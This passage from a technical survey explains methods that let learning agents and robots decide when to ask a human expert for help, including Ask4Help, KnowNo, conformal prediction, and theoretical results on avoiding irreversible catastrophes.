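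Working backwards requires knowing how often each party falls. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) treats the case where nobody knows this in advance. Its algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for what each person or machine does in each state, and another for how the environment responds. Before every run it chooses the switching policy that would be best under the most favorable values in these ranges, and afterwards it narrows the ranges. The paper proves that the average excess cost per step, compared with the best switching policy, tends to zero as the number of steps grows. Because the two sets of ranges are separate, several teams can share what they learn about the environment while each learns about its own members. However, the method has to give someone control to find out how good they are, which is dangerous when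 a mistake could mean a real fall.

### Adding a policy to a finished novice

The most direct design leaves the novice as it is and trains a small network, the coordination policy, to decide who acts. *Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) does this for simulated household robots. In one task, the robot must find an object, such as an apple, and stop within a meter of it. At each step, the coordination policy receives the novice's internal memory of the run so far and chooses whether the novice or the expert acts. During training, the expert is a program that knows the map and computes the shortest path.

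A failed run subtracts 10 from the reward, the first request in a run subtracts 1, and each step by the expert subtracts another 0.01. The trained policy uses about 17 expert steps per run, so asking for help subtracts 1.17 in total. Help therefore raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 11.7 percentage points. If a failure subtracted 30, a reduction of more than 3.9 points would be enough, and if it subtracted only 1, help could never raise the expected reward. Singh and colleagues trained a single policy on thirty failure penalties between 1 and 30 and gave it the current penalty as an input, so the user can change how readily the robot asks without retraining the policy.

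In homes the robot had not seen before, its success rate rose from 52% to 86%, with the expert taking 13% of the steps. A policy that asked at random needed the expert for 41% of the steps to exceed 90% success, while the learned policy exceeded 92% with the expert taking 17%. The learned policy also beat a rule that asks when the margin, one of the confidence scores, is low. When the expert was available for only 20 steps per run, the learned policy succeeded 70% of the time and the margin rule 61%. On a harder task, putting a room back in order, the novice alone succeeded 6.9% of the time. The learned policy reached 90.4% with the expert taking 39% of the steps. The margin rule reached 89.9%, but the expert took 63% of the steps.

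The robot's success rate rose much more than the efficiency of its paths. Singh and colleagues consider this natural, because a good policy should ask only after the robot has searched thoroughly, and by then it has travelled a long way. The novice learns nothing from the help, so it may ask repeatedly in the same state.

### Choosing what to ask for

A coordination policy can have more than two actions. In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021), a simulated robot looking for an object in a house can move, stop, or request one of three things, which are a description of where it is, a description of the goal, or a subgoal, meaning a nearer place on the way. The robot puts a subgoal on top of a stack, pursues it, and returns to the task below when it decides it has reached the subgoal. Each move or request carries a penalty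 of 0.01, and stopping carries a penalty equal to the remaining distance to the goal.

The novice first learned to navigate from detailed descriptions of its surroundings. Nguyen and colleagues then gave it poorer descriptions, to imitate the worse perception it would have in a real house, and trained the policy that decides what to request. The table shows success rates on new tasks.

| Requests | Familiar house, new starting room | Familiar house, new kind of object | Unfamiliar house |
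|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| As many as the learned policy makes, mostly at random times | 78.8% | 68.5% | 12.7% |
| Learned policy | 85.8% | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| Learned policy, assistant ignores which request was made | 81.1% | 71.2% | 16.1% |
| Learned policy, novice always reaches its subgoals | 94.3% | 95.1% | 92.6% |

The second and third rows differ mainly in when the agent asks, which makes a difference of about 7 to 10 percentage points. The learned policy asks about the goal once, at the start, and makes most of its requests for subgoals in the middle of a run, after its own attempts have failed. The last row is an upper limit, since no real novice reaches every subgoal. It suggests that the main obstacle in unfamiliar houses was following the advice, which better timing cannot fix.

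Allowing subgoals of subgoals raised success in unfamiliar houses from 21.6% to 33.5% in a validation test, but lowered it from 86.9% to 83.2% in familiar houses with new starting rooms. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to a critic that overestimated the return from asking for subgoals.

### Return estimates without an expert

A reinforcement learning agent already estimates its own return, so a simpler design is to ask when that estimate is low. *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (Bennetot, Charisi and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. If the best available move had a value below a threshold, an expert moved instead. All values started at zero, so the agent asked constantly at first and less often as the values rose. It needed far fewer moves early in training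 than an agent without help, but hardly differed from one that received an expert move every second turn.

Even a perfect player can have a low value. In this puzzle the winning move earns 100 and the discount factor is 0.8, so a perfect player's best move is worth 100 when one move remains, 51 when four remain and 41 when five remain. With a threshold of 50, a perfect player would ask whenever it was at least five moves from the end. The rule depends only on V(novice), not on how much better the expert would do.

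Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, use the variance of the return instead of its average. Their method, HULA, learns two quantities: Q, the expected return, and M, the expected square of the return. The variance is M − Q². Since the return is the current reward r plus γ times the return from the next state, squaring it gives a recursion much like the Bellman equation:

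M(s, a) = r² + 2γ r Q(s′, a′) + γ² M(s′, a′).

(The formula printed in the paper lacks the factor r in the middle term.) After training, the agent asks whenever the variance is at or above a threshold. In the paper's introduction, the agent instead asks when the variance is below the threshold, but the algorithm and the reasoning show clearly that this is an error. High variance means that the run could go well or badly, and Singi and colleagues expect help to matter most in such cases.

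At the ledge, the novice alone earns 10 with a probability of 0.6, so its expected return Q is 6, its expected squared return M is 60, and the variance is 60 − 36 = 24. Without discounting, the variance is 24 at all ten steps of the corridor, because the same possible fall lies ahead at each one, so the agent would ask at every step or at none. With γ = 0.9, the variance is 24 at the ledge, 19.4 one step before it and 3.6 at the start, so with a threshold of 20 the agent asks only at the ledge. The variance is also highest when the novice is equally likely to fall or succeed. A novice that falls 90% of the time has a variance of 9, the same as one that falls 10% of the time, and a novice that always falls has a variance of zero and never asks.

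HULA's great advantage is that it needs no expert during training. Singi and colleagues compared it with agents that could call the expert as an extra action, at a penalty, and that each made about 70,000 such calls in training. They tested the agents on small grid worlds where the agent often slips or cannot tell where it is. HULA did about as well as the others on a map with traps, and better on a map with ambiguous places when it could make between three and eight calls. The other agents did better on a map with a dangerous shortcut, which they had learned to head for because they could call the expert there. HULA's agent had trained alone, so it could not learn to plan on getting help and took the long way round.

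### States that cannot be undone

An agent sometimes needs a person to rescue it rather than advise it. A robot arm practicing picking up a mug, for example, may push the mug off the table and be unable to continue until a person puts it back. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to recognize such states, so that nobody has to watch them practice. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to predict whether the agent could still get back to its starting conditions, and asks for a reset when the predicted probability falls below 0.5.

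The classifier needs labels from a person, but not for every state. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can label a whole run by using binary search to find the first irreversible state. For a run of 100,000 steps, 17 checks are enough. PAINT also gives every action that leads to an irreversible state a fixed value lower than any the agent could otherwise receive, so the agent learns to avoid such states as well as to report them.

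On two simulated tasks, moving a mug and inserting a peg, the agents asked for 80 and 124 resets, about one for every 25,000 steps. The number leveled off as training went on. In a maze, the agent needed labels for 3,260 states instead of all 200,000. The classifier marked almost everything off the path to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. This did no harm in the maze because it kept the agent on the right path, but an agent that strayed once deployed would ask for help it didn't need. Xie and colleagues also warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may miss them and the agent will ask for help late. Because PAINT asks only after the accident, it is better suited to mistakes a person can reverse, such as dropping a mug, than to permanent damage, such as breaking one.

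### What the training must provide

Learning when to ask takes many requests. In the corridor, a policy that asks at random averages 2.75, but single runs vary around this by about 4, so it takes a few hundred runs to discover that a request at the third step lowers the average by 1. At five requests per run, that is over a thousand requests for a ten-step task. Few people would answer that many, so researchers usually train with a program that stands in for the expert. Singh and colleagues trained with such a program for 15 million steps and used people only in the final test. Nguyen and colleagues assume an assistant who is always present and knows the robot's position, the goal and the best route.

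Recorded data can take the place of a live expert. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used records of 134 simulated missions, in which operators could give the robot a new waypoint, to train a policy for robots that explore tunnels. The training lowers the value of choices that rarely occur in the records to avoid overestimating them.

The reward and the penalty for asking must also be set correctly, because the policy will exploit any mistake in them. When Nguyen and colleagues set a penalty of 0.5 for every move and request, their robot learned to stop at once and failed every task. Jiang and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a step on which the robot explores new ground, but between 6 and 11 if a request led to that progress. This could reward the robot for asking when it would have managed alone. They nevertheless report fewer unnecessary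 requests than with a fixed rule that asks when the robot stands still or finds nothing new.

Finally, the training situations must resemble those the agent will meet in use, because the policy learns the value of help from them. Researchers can meet this condition artificially by training a policy on the test conditions themselves, which gives a skyline (an estimate of the best achievable performance) but not a practical method.

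### Why mastery teaches an agent never to ask

The last condition conflicts with the usual way of building agents, which is to train the novice until it masters its tasks. Suppose a designer then trains the coordination policy on the same tasks. For a coordination policy μ, let J(μ) be the expected task reward and n(μ) the expected number of requests per run. Let J(novice) be the task reward of the novice alone. The novice has mastered the tasks if no combination of novice and expert earns more, so that J(μ) ≤ J(novice) for every μ. Then:

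1. The total that training maximizes is J(μ) − c × n(μ).
2. By mastery, this is at most J(novice) − c × n(μ).
3. If the help cost c is above zero and μ ever asks, this is less than J(novice).
4. J(novice) is exactly what a policy that never asks receives.

Never asking therefore beats every policy that asks, and a switching cost widens the gap. The result hardly changes if the novice is very good but not perfect. If perfect play would earn δ more than the novice does, a policy that does at least as well as never asking can make at most δ / c requests per run on average. For example, if the novice succeeds 99% of the time at a task worth 10, then δ = 0.1. With a help cost of c = 1, the policy can ask at most once every ten runs, or in 0.05% of steps if each run has 200 steps.

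The proof covers only the situations that occur in training. The network could in principle output "expert acts" in a new situation, but asking for help never increased the reward in training. A network that ignores its input and always outputs "novice acts" would therefore receive the highest possible total reward. In CoinRun, the novice collects nearly every coin as long as the coin is at the far wall. A coordination policy trained on those levels learns not to ask for help, and nothing in that training teaches it to ask when the coin moves.

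Singh and colleagues avoided the problem by holding back data from the novice. They trained it on 45 of 60 simulated homes and trained the coordination policy on the other 15, where the novice often failed. Even 6 homes were enough to come within 2 percentage points of the same success rate. The weaker the novice is during training, the more often the policy learns to ask. When Singh and colleagues replaced the novice with one that moved at random, the expert took 99% of the steps. Developers who train a coding agent to ask about missing requirements likewise need tasks that it cannot finish without asking.

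Another remedy is to train the coordination policy with a weakened novice. *YRC-Bench* gives this novice half the usual training for the game tasks, and 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for a robot arm. The weakened novice makes mistakes on familiar tasks, so asking for help sometimes improves the outcome, but its mistakes may differ from those of the fully trained novice. A half-trained CoinRun novice presumably falls into pits and runs into enemies, so the policy would learn to ask for help there. The fully trained novice doesn't need that help, and the policy would not have learned to ask when the novice runs past a coin.

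The designer may not notice the problem until the agent is in use, because a policy that never asks looks ideal on the training tasks. The duo-ai documentation points out that, in this case, performance in training doesn't predict which policy will do best in the test.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

The proof assumes that training maximizes the average reward on familiar tasks. An agent that instead prepares for several possible rewards can master its training tasks and still ask for help on unfamiliar ones. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this with an agent trained on pictures of handwritten digits and then shown pictures of clothing and letters. Ten of its actions each name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct. The eleventh, asking for help, always earns 0.25.

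An ordinary agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. When shown clothing, it asked for help less than 2% of the time. Mohammedalamen and colleagues instead trained 2,000 networks to predict the rewards. Their *k-of-N* method repeatedly draws N of these networks, finds the k under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy for those k. Suppose three networks predict that calling a boot a "7" will earn 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and all three predict that asking will earn 0.25. An ordinary agent answers "7" because the average prediction for that answer is 0.33, but a cautious agent asks because the worst prediction is 0.

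The most cautious version used only the worst of 20 networks. When it computed a separate policy for each picture, it asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of the letters, but only 2% of the new digits. The letters it did not ask about usually looked like digits, as "o" and "s" do. When it computed one policy for all the pictures, it used the network that was worst on average rather than the worst for each picture, and it asked for help on only 29% of the clothing pictures and 6% of the letters.

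The agent also has to learn what help is worth. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained on 1% of the digits, the cautious versions did not ask more than the others, because the networks had not yet learned that asking earns a small but steady reward. In another version of the task, help was not always available, and the agent asked only when a signal in the input showed that help was available.

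These results show a way around the mastery argument, but the method needs access to the new situations when it computes the policy, an exact model of how each action changes the state, and a table of all states, which would be impossible to store for a game like CoinRun. Like any ensemble, it also misses mistakes that all its networks share.

### Imperfect experts

Another advantage of learning from outcomes is that it takes the expert's mistakes into account. If the expert in the corridor fell more than 30% of the time, asking at the ledge would lower the expected total, and a policy trained with that expert would learn not to ask. But if the expert in use is worse than the one in training, the policy may ask when it shouldn't. For example, a policy trained with the original expert keeps asking at the ledge even if the person who answers falls 35% of the time, and it then earns 5.5 on average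 instead of the 6 it would earn alone.

Ask4Help proved fairly robust to a change of helper. In a trial with 131 runs, the robot succeeded 87.7% of the time with the path-finding program it had trained with, 81.6% with eleven human helpers, and 55.7% without help. Some of the people ended the run when they saw the object, although the robot was still more than a meter away from it. When Singh and colleagues replaced 40% of the program's actions with random ones, the robot still succeeded 80.2% of the time. With 80% random actions, success dropped to 61.8%, and the program's share of the steps rose from 11% to 20%. The policy could not detect that its helper had become nearly useless, so it asked for more help as the runs went worse.

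Jiang and colleagues use a network that chooses when to ask for help and predicts how helpful an intervention will be. It estimates how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a human intervention. The second estimate depends on the state and on how earlier interventions turned out. In simulations and a study with real users, they found that the policy helped inexperienced operators most, without making experienced ones less effective.

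Help can also fail to arrive, and Banik and Hovakimyan include the chance that a human's attempt to take control succeeds. If that chance is q at the ledge, and asking subtracts 1 whether or not the attempt succeeds, asking is worth 6 + 3.5q − 1, which exceeds 6 only if q is above about 29%.

In related work, an agent can consult an imperfect controller while it is still learning its task. Asking carries no penalty, but at each step the agent must choose between its own action and the controller's. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compares five such methods under the same conditions, with 50 or 100 training runs for each method and task. The table gives the final returns, on a different scale in each column.

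| How the agent uses the controller | Aircraft that can crash, weak controller | Water tanks, near-optimal controller | Glass furnace, middling controller | Running robot, weak controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −6,099 | 243.1 | 5,406 | 666.9 |
| Takes whichever action has the higher estimated value | 9,536 | 239.4 | 5,413 | 813.5 |
| Controller starts each run and hands over earlier and earlier | 9,291 | 239.0 | 5,405 | 817.5 |
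| Controller acts alone in the first part of training | 9,651 | 237.2 | 5,409 | 773.5 |
| Adds a limited correction to the controller's action | 3,211 | 250.4 | 5,424 | 738.8 |
| Chooses at random, weighted by cautious value estimates | 9,409 | 242.7 | 5,416 | 751.2 |

No method is best everywhere. A limited correction works well if the controller is nearly right and poorly if it is far off, as with the aircraft. When asking carries no penalty, the ideal rule is to take the action with the higher estimated value, yet on the water tanks this did slightly worse than ignoring the controller. Berthelot and colleagues attribute this to the agent never trying its own action where the controller's looks better, which leaves the estimate for its own action out of date. By the same logic, a novice that keeps learning but always asks in some state will not find out that it could now cope there alone.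 Choosing between the two actions at random, with odds that favor the better-looking one, keeps both estimates up to date.

The rankings also changed when the controller was badly tuned. With a well-tuned controller, letting it act alone early in training gave the best result for the aircraft. With a badly tuned one, this method ended at −6,590, below the −6,099 of an agent with no controller, because the agent had filled its memory with poor examples and received no further advice. The random choice ended at −4,745. From such results on the same four tasks, Berthelot and colleagues derived a rule for choosing a method based on how good the expert is, whether a mistake can end the run, and whether errors are more likely in training or in use. The rule still needs testing on other tasks.

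## What can be guaranteed about mistakes and requests

Most of the methods described so far don't guarantee a limit on how often the novice will make mistakes in use, but two kinds of theoretical result do. Conformal prediction limits the share of cases in which a wrong action goes undetected, assuming that new cases come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. Other results, which deal with irreversible mistakes, limit both the total risk and the number of requests, assuming that what the expert did in one situation is informative about similar ones.

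### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction chooses the threshold of a confidence score so that the error rate stays below a set limit, even if the score is badly calibrated. The designer needs *calibration cases*, which are situations outside the training data for which someone has recorded the right action. With 19 such cases and an error limit of 10%, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each calibration case, compute the score 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right action.
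2. Sort the 19 scores and take the 18th smallest. In general, with N cases and an error limit ε, take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18.
3. In a new situation, form the set of all actions whose score is no higher than this value.
4. Act if the set contains exactly one action, and otherwise ask for help.

Suppose the 18th smallest score is 0.7, so the set contains every action with a probability of at least 0.3. A robot has to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and everything else 0.10, the set contains both bowls and the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains only the plastic bowl and the robot acts.

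To see why this works, count the new situation as a 20th case. The cases are *exchangeable* if every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The right action is in the set whenever its score is among the lowest 18, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. The general guarantee is

P(the set contains the right action) ≥ 1 − ε.

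It holds for any model and any distribution of cases, as long as the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable.

This probability is an average over all kinds of cases. If 90% of a robot's tasks are easy and 10% are hard, its sets meet a 10% error limit even if they always contain the right action for easy tasks and never do for hard ones. The limit also doesn't apply separately to the cases where the robot acts alone. If the robot asks for help in 60% of cases and all its failures occur in the other 40%, an overall failure rate of 10% means it fails in 25% of the cases where it acts alone.

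The probability is also an average over calibration sets, and a designer who has only one may be unlucky. The *coverage* of a threshold is the share of new cases in which the robot's set of actions contains the right one. With 19 calibration cases, coverage averages 90%, but it has about an 8% chance of being below 80% and about a 1% chance of being below 70%. Stricter limits need more calibration cases. A limit of 1% needs at least 99. With only 19, the threshold would have to be the 20th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to include every action and always ask.

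### KnowNo

The best-known use of this method for asking for help is KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023, *Robots That Ask For Help*). Long answers get low probabilities, so KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. The language model proposes four different next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model's probabilities for the five option letters serve as confidence scores. If the set contains more than one option, a person picks the right one, or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

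Ren and colleagues calibrated the system on 400 cases. Labeling them took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. They made the threshold slightly stricter than the basic formula requires, so that the promised success rate holds for 99% of possible calibration sets rather than only on average across them.

Tasks with several steps need a guarantee for the whole task, because the risk of error grows with every step. Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one calibration case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave the right action at any step. If that probability passes the threshold, the probabilities at all the other steps do too.

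A robot that takes a wrong step could also end up in situations that never occur in the calibration tasks, where every earlier step was right. This doesn't affect the guarantee. As long as every set contains the right action, the robot either takes that action or learns it from the person, so it makes no wrong steps. The first set without the right action already counts as a failure, whatever happens afterwards.

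In simulation, a robot arm had to move blocks and bowls by following instructions that were vague about which object, how many, or where. With a target of 85%, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than any method it was compared with, including asking the language model directly whether it was certain. Ren and colleagues then tested two real robots, one that sorted toy food according to a person's partly unknown preferences and one that moved and threw away objects in an office kitchen. The table compares KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of probability until their total reaches a chosen level. The researchers tuned this rule to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo does.

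| Task and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | none | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food, no help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | none | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

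KnowNo lowered the ask rate by 14 percentage points on both robots. Ren and colleagues report that it reduced help by 10% to 24% across all their experiments, and by the most where instructions were most ambiguous. The robots still needed a lot of help, and the sorting robot asked at least once in 92% of its tasks.

The kitchen robot missed its target for completed tasks because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out the plan, and that the person answers correctly. It also treats all failures alike, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a drink in the wrong drawer.

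The guarantee does not limit how often the system asks for help. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favor the last two answer letters whatever they stood for, the system still chose the right plan 87% of the time in the kitchen tasks, but its rate of asking for help rose from 67% to 86%. As long as the assumptions hold, a worse confidence score leads to more requests rather than more mistakes.

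Even with perfect probabilities, the method minimizes the average size of the sets, not how often the robot asks. A set of one option and a set of three have the same average size as two sets of two, but they lead to one request instead of two. The robot may also ask needless questions, such as which of two sodas to bring when the person would be equally happy with either.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

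Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, but a small shift weakens the guarantee only slightly. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a shift of distance ρ lowers the guaranteed coverage by at most ρ. If 15% of the kitchens in use contain something that no calibration kitchen contained, and the rest are unchanged, the distance is 0.15 and a 90% guarantee falls to 75%. CoinRun levels in which the coin is never at the far wall are at distance 1 from the training levels, so the guaranteed coverage is zero.

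Actual coverage can be much better than this worst case. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model on school mathematics with a target of 88%, and found that coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum even on graduate-level science questions. But that minimum can be very low, so coverage above it may still be far below the target.

If the designer knows how the inputs will change, reweighting the calibration cases can restore the guarantee. As *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains, each case gets the weight

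w(x) = density of x in use / density of x in calibration.

Suppose 80% of the calibration cases come from daytime and 20% from night, but the robot will work equally often in both. Each day case then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each night case gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Weighting works only if the right answer for each input stays the same and the calibration set contains some cases of every kind. The theory also requires the exact weights, but in practice they have to be estimated. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, derive limits on the resulting risk that depend on the error in the estimated weights.

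Another approach adjusts the threshold during use. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 to maintain coverage while the distribution changes. It basically makes the sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success. ConformalDAgger, from *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), adjusts a robot's uncertainty to the expert it works with during use. When the person teaching the robot to wipe a whiteboard switched from straight lines to a zigzag, the robot's uncertainty rose and it asked for more help. EnsembleDAgger, which relies on disagreement between networks, did not detect the need for more feedback.

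KnowNo's direct successors mostly address other weaknesses. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduces the number of requests by training the language model in a way that accounts for its later use. The training penalizes the most probable wrong action when its probability exceeds the threshold and the right action is already in the set. Before any training on the task, a small language model needed help at every step to reach 95% coverage in a grid world. Ordinary training reduced its ask rate to 12.7%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 9.7%.

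With the old threshold, the model achieved 98.1% coverage and an ask rate of only 6% on new grids with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. This is encouraging, but no theorem guaranteed it, and the new grids were smaller than the old ones, so the tasks may have been easier.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. It sets the threshold for asking by running whole tasks and recording whether they succeed, so it also counts failures where the plan was right but the robot did not complete the task. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal sets to a model that checks a robot's proposed actions, but the calibration cases must still come from the same distribution as the cases in use.

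*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) presents a method for deciding when to reword a robot's instructions and calibrates it on scenes that the researchers altered. The guarantee covers scenes altered in similar ways, but not changes that nobody anticipated.

A robot can also cause a distribution shift itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that changing a control policy can change the distribution of future scores, which can invalidate the guarantee. A novice that learns from the expert's answers may therefore need new calibration cases.

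### A model of irreparable mistakes

Adjusting a threshold after a mistake doesn't help if the mistake is fatal. A low error rate isn't enough either when there are many decisions. If each of 10,000 decisions carries an independent 0.1% risk of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster in all of them is about 0.005%.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore aim to limit the total risk. At each of T time steps, the novice sees an input x and either chooses an action y or asks the expert and takes the expert's action. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, provided that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs of all T steps gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the novice's *regret* is

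regret = product of the expert's payoffs − product of the novice's payoffs,

where both products use the same inputs. If the expert would get through with a probability of 99% and the novice with 96%, the regret is 0.03. The novice never sees a payoff, because in reality people observe whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the expert's answers.

A good method should bring both the regret and the ask rate toward zero as T grows. The novice would then be almost as safe as the expert while acting almost entirely alone. It may still be unsafe, since the expert may also make mistakes.

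To act alone, the novice has to apply the expert's past answers to new inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call the assumption that allows this *local generalization*:

|μ(x, expert's action in x) − μ(x, expert's action in x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

If the novice does in situation x what the expert did in a similar situation x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, the added risk is at most 0.002.

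*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the assumption with spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for an encoding that records only the size but still hold for one that places the two spots far apart.

### Why asking rarely is dangerous in general

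Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, a novice's regret approaches 1 if its ask rate goes to zero, so the novice can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the expert is perfectly safe. The only way to rule this out in general is for the number of requests to grow in proportion to the number of steps.

The proof uses a problem whose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, with the risk highest in the middle and zero at the borders. The safe action can therefore change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

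Suppose there are 100 million steps and a million sections, L is 1, and the novice asks 10,000 times. In at least 99% of the sections, the novice never gets an answer and can only guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds an average catastrophe risk of one in four million, but about 50 million of them reduce the novice's chance of avoiding catastrophe to roughly four in a million.

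The number of sections must be between the number of requests and the number of steps. If there were too few sections, the novice could ask in each one. If there were as many sections as steps, each would be so narrow that a wrong guess would carry almost no risk, and the novice would have a fair chance of succeeding.

### When both regret and ask rate go to zero

In this construction, the expert's answers can follow any pattern, but real experts often follow simpler rules. Suppose an expert driver brakes whenever the car ahead is closer than some distance that the novice doesn't know. Once the novice sees the expert brake at 30 meters, it knows to brake at every shorter distance.

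The *VC dimension* measures how flexible a class of policies is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each input. For the braking rules it is 1, because no rule brakes for the farther of two cars but not for the nearer one. It grows with the number of sections in the construction with the sections.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that regret and ask rate can both go to zero if the expert's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension and no set of inputs is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be if all inputs were equally likely. If an adversary may choose the exact inputs, the class must instead have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter requirement. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. These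 conditions are also standard for learning when there is no risk of catastrophe, so access to an expert makes up for the added danger.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every policy in the class, or in a finite approximation of it, the same weight.
2. At each step, ask the expert with a small fixed probability, whatever the input. Use the answer to lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
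3. If this random request does not occur, draw a policy according to the weights and note the action it proposes.
4. Find the nearest earlier input on which step 5 led to a request and the expert chose that same action.
5. If it is farther away than a threshold, or there is none, ask for help and record the answer. Otherwise take the proposed action.

The random requests limit the number of mistakes, because policies that disagree with the expert gradually lose their weight. The distance rule limits the risk of each mistake to L times the threshold, so the total added risk is at most the product of these two limits. The distance rule can't trigger requests forever, since each answer covers the inputs around it and eventually little uncovered space remains.

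The table shows how these quantities change with the number of steps, using the formulas in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's 2024 version of the paper for inputs that are single numbers, with L = 1. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so it shows the trend rather than what a real novice would achieve.

| | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Distance threshold | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
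| Mistakes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total added risk of catastrophe | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ask rate | 11% | 3.3% |

The novice makes more mistakes in a longer run, but the risk of each one shrinks faster than their number grows.

### How the asking rule differs from a novelty score

Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that an out-of-distribution detector could supply the distance in this rule. But an ordinary novelty score compares the input with everything the novice met in training, whether or not anyone checked what it did there. The asking rule compares the input only with those for which the expert gave an answer, so the novice can still ask for help in a situation it has met many times without asking.

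The rule also depends on what the novice is about to do. Suppose the threshold is 5 meters, and the expert has braked at 30 meters and kept going at 80. At 32 meters, a novice that proposes to brake acts, because the expert braked at an input only 2 meters away. If it proposes to keep going, it asks, because the nearest input where the expert kept going is 48 meters away. A novelty score would be the same in both cases.

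The random requests can also reveal a mistake when the novice is confident and the input looks familiar, where neither a confidence score nor a novelty score would prompt a request.

Both the asking rule and a novelty score still need a suitable measure of distance. The algorithm must be able to compute distances in an encoding for which local generalization holds, though it doesn't have to know L. If moving a coin changes only a few pixels of an image, two levels that require different actions are very close together. Local generalization then holds only with a very large L, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

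### Reward in a world without resets

The model above covers only avoiding catastrophe, not doing a task well, and it compares the novice with the expert on the same inputs. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues remove both restrictions. In their extension, actions determine which states come next, some states have no way back, and the novice has to collect reward.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty of learning when a mistake can be permanent. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A novice without help or prior knowledge can't tell which is which, and it can't undo its choice after trying one. Regret here is the difference in reward between two separate runs from the same start, one by the expert and one by the novice. If the novice enters Hell, its regret includes all the reward it missed by not entering Heaven.

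The same algorithm, with different settings, also solves this problem. The proof treats any departure from the states the expert would have reached as a catastrophe. Suppose the total probability of such a departure is δ. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a departure loses at most T over T steps, so the expected loss is at most about δ × T, or δ per step. If the algorithm brings δ down to zero, the average loss per step therefore also goes to zero.

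Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues consider this possibly the first formal proof that an agent can obtain high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets. Progress can be extremely slow, though. If n numbers describe a state, the ask rate falls roughly in proportion to

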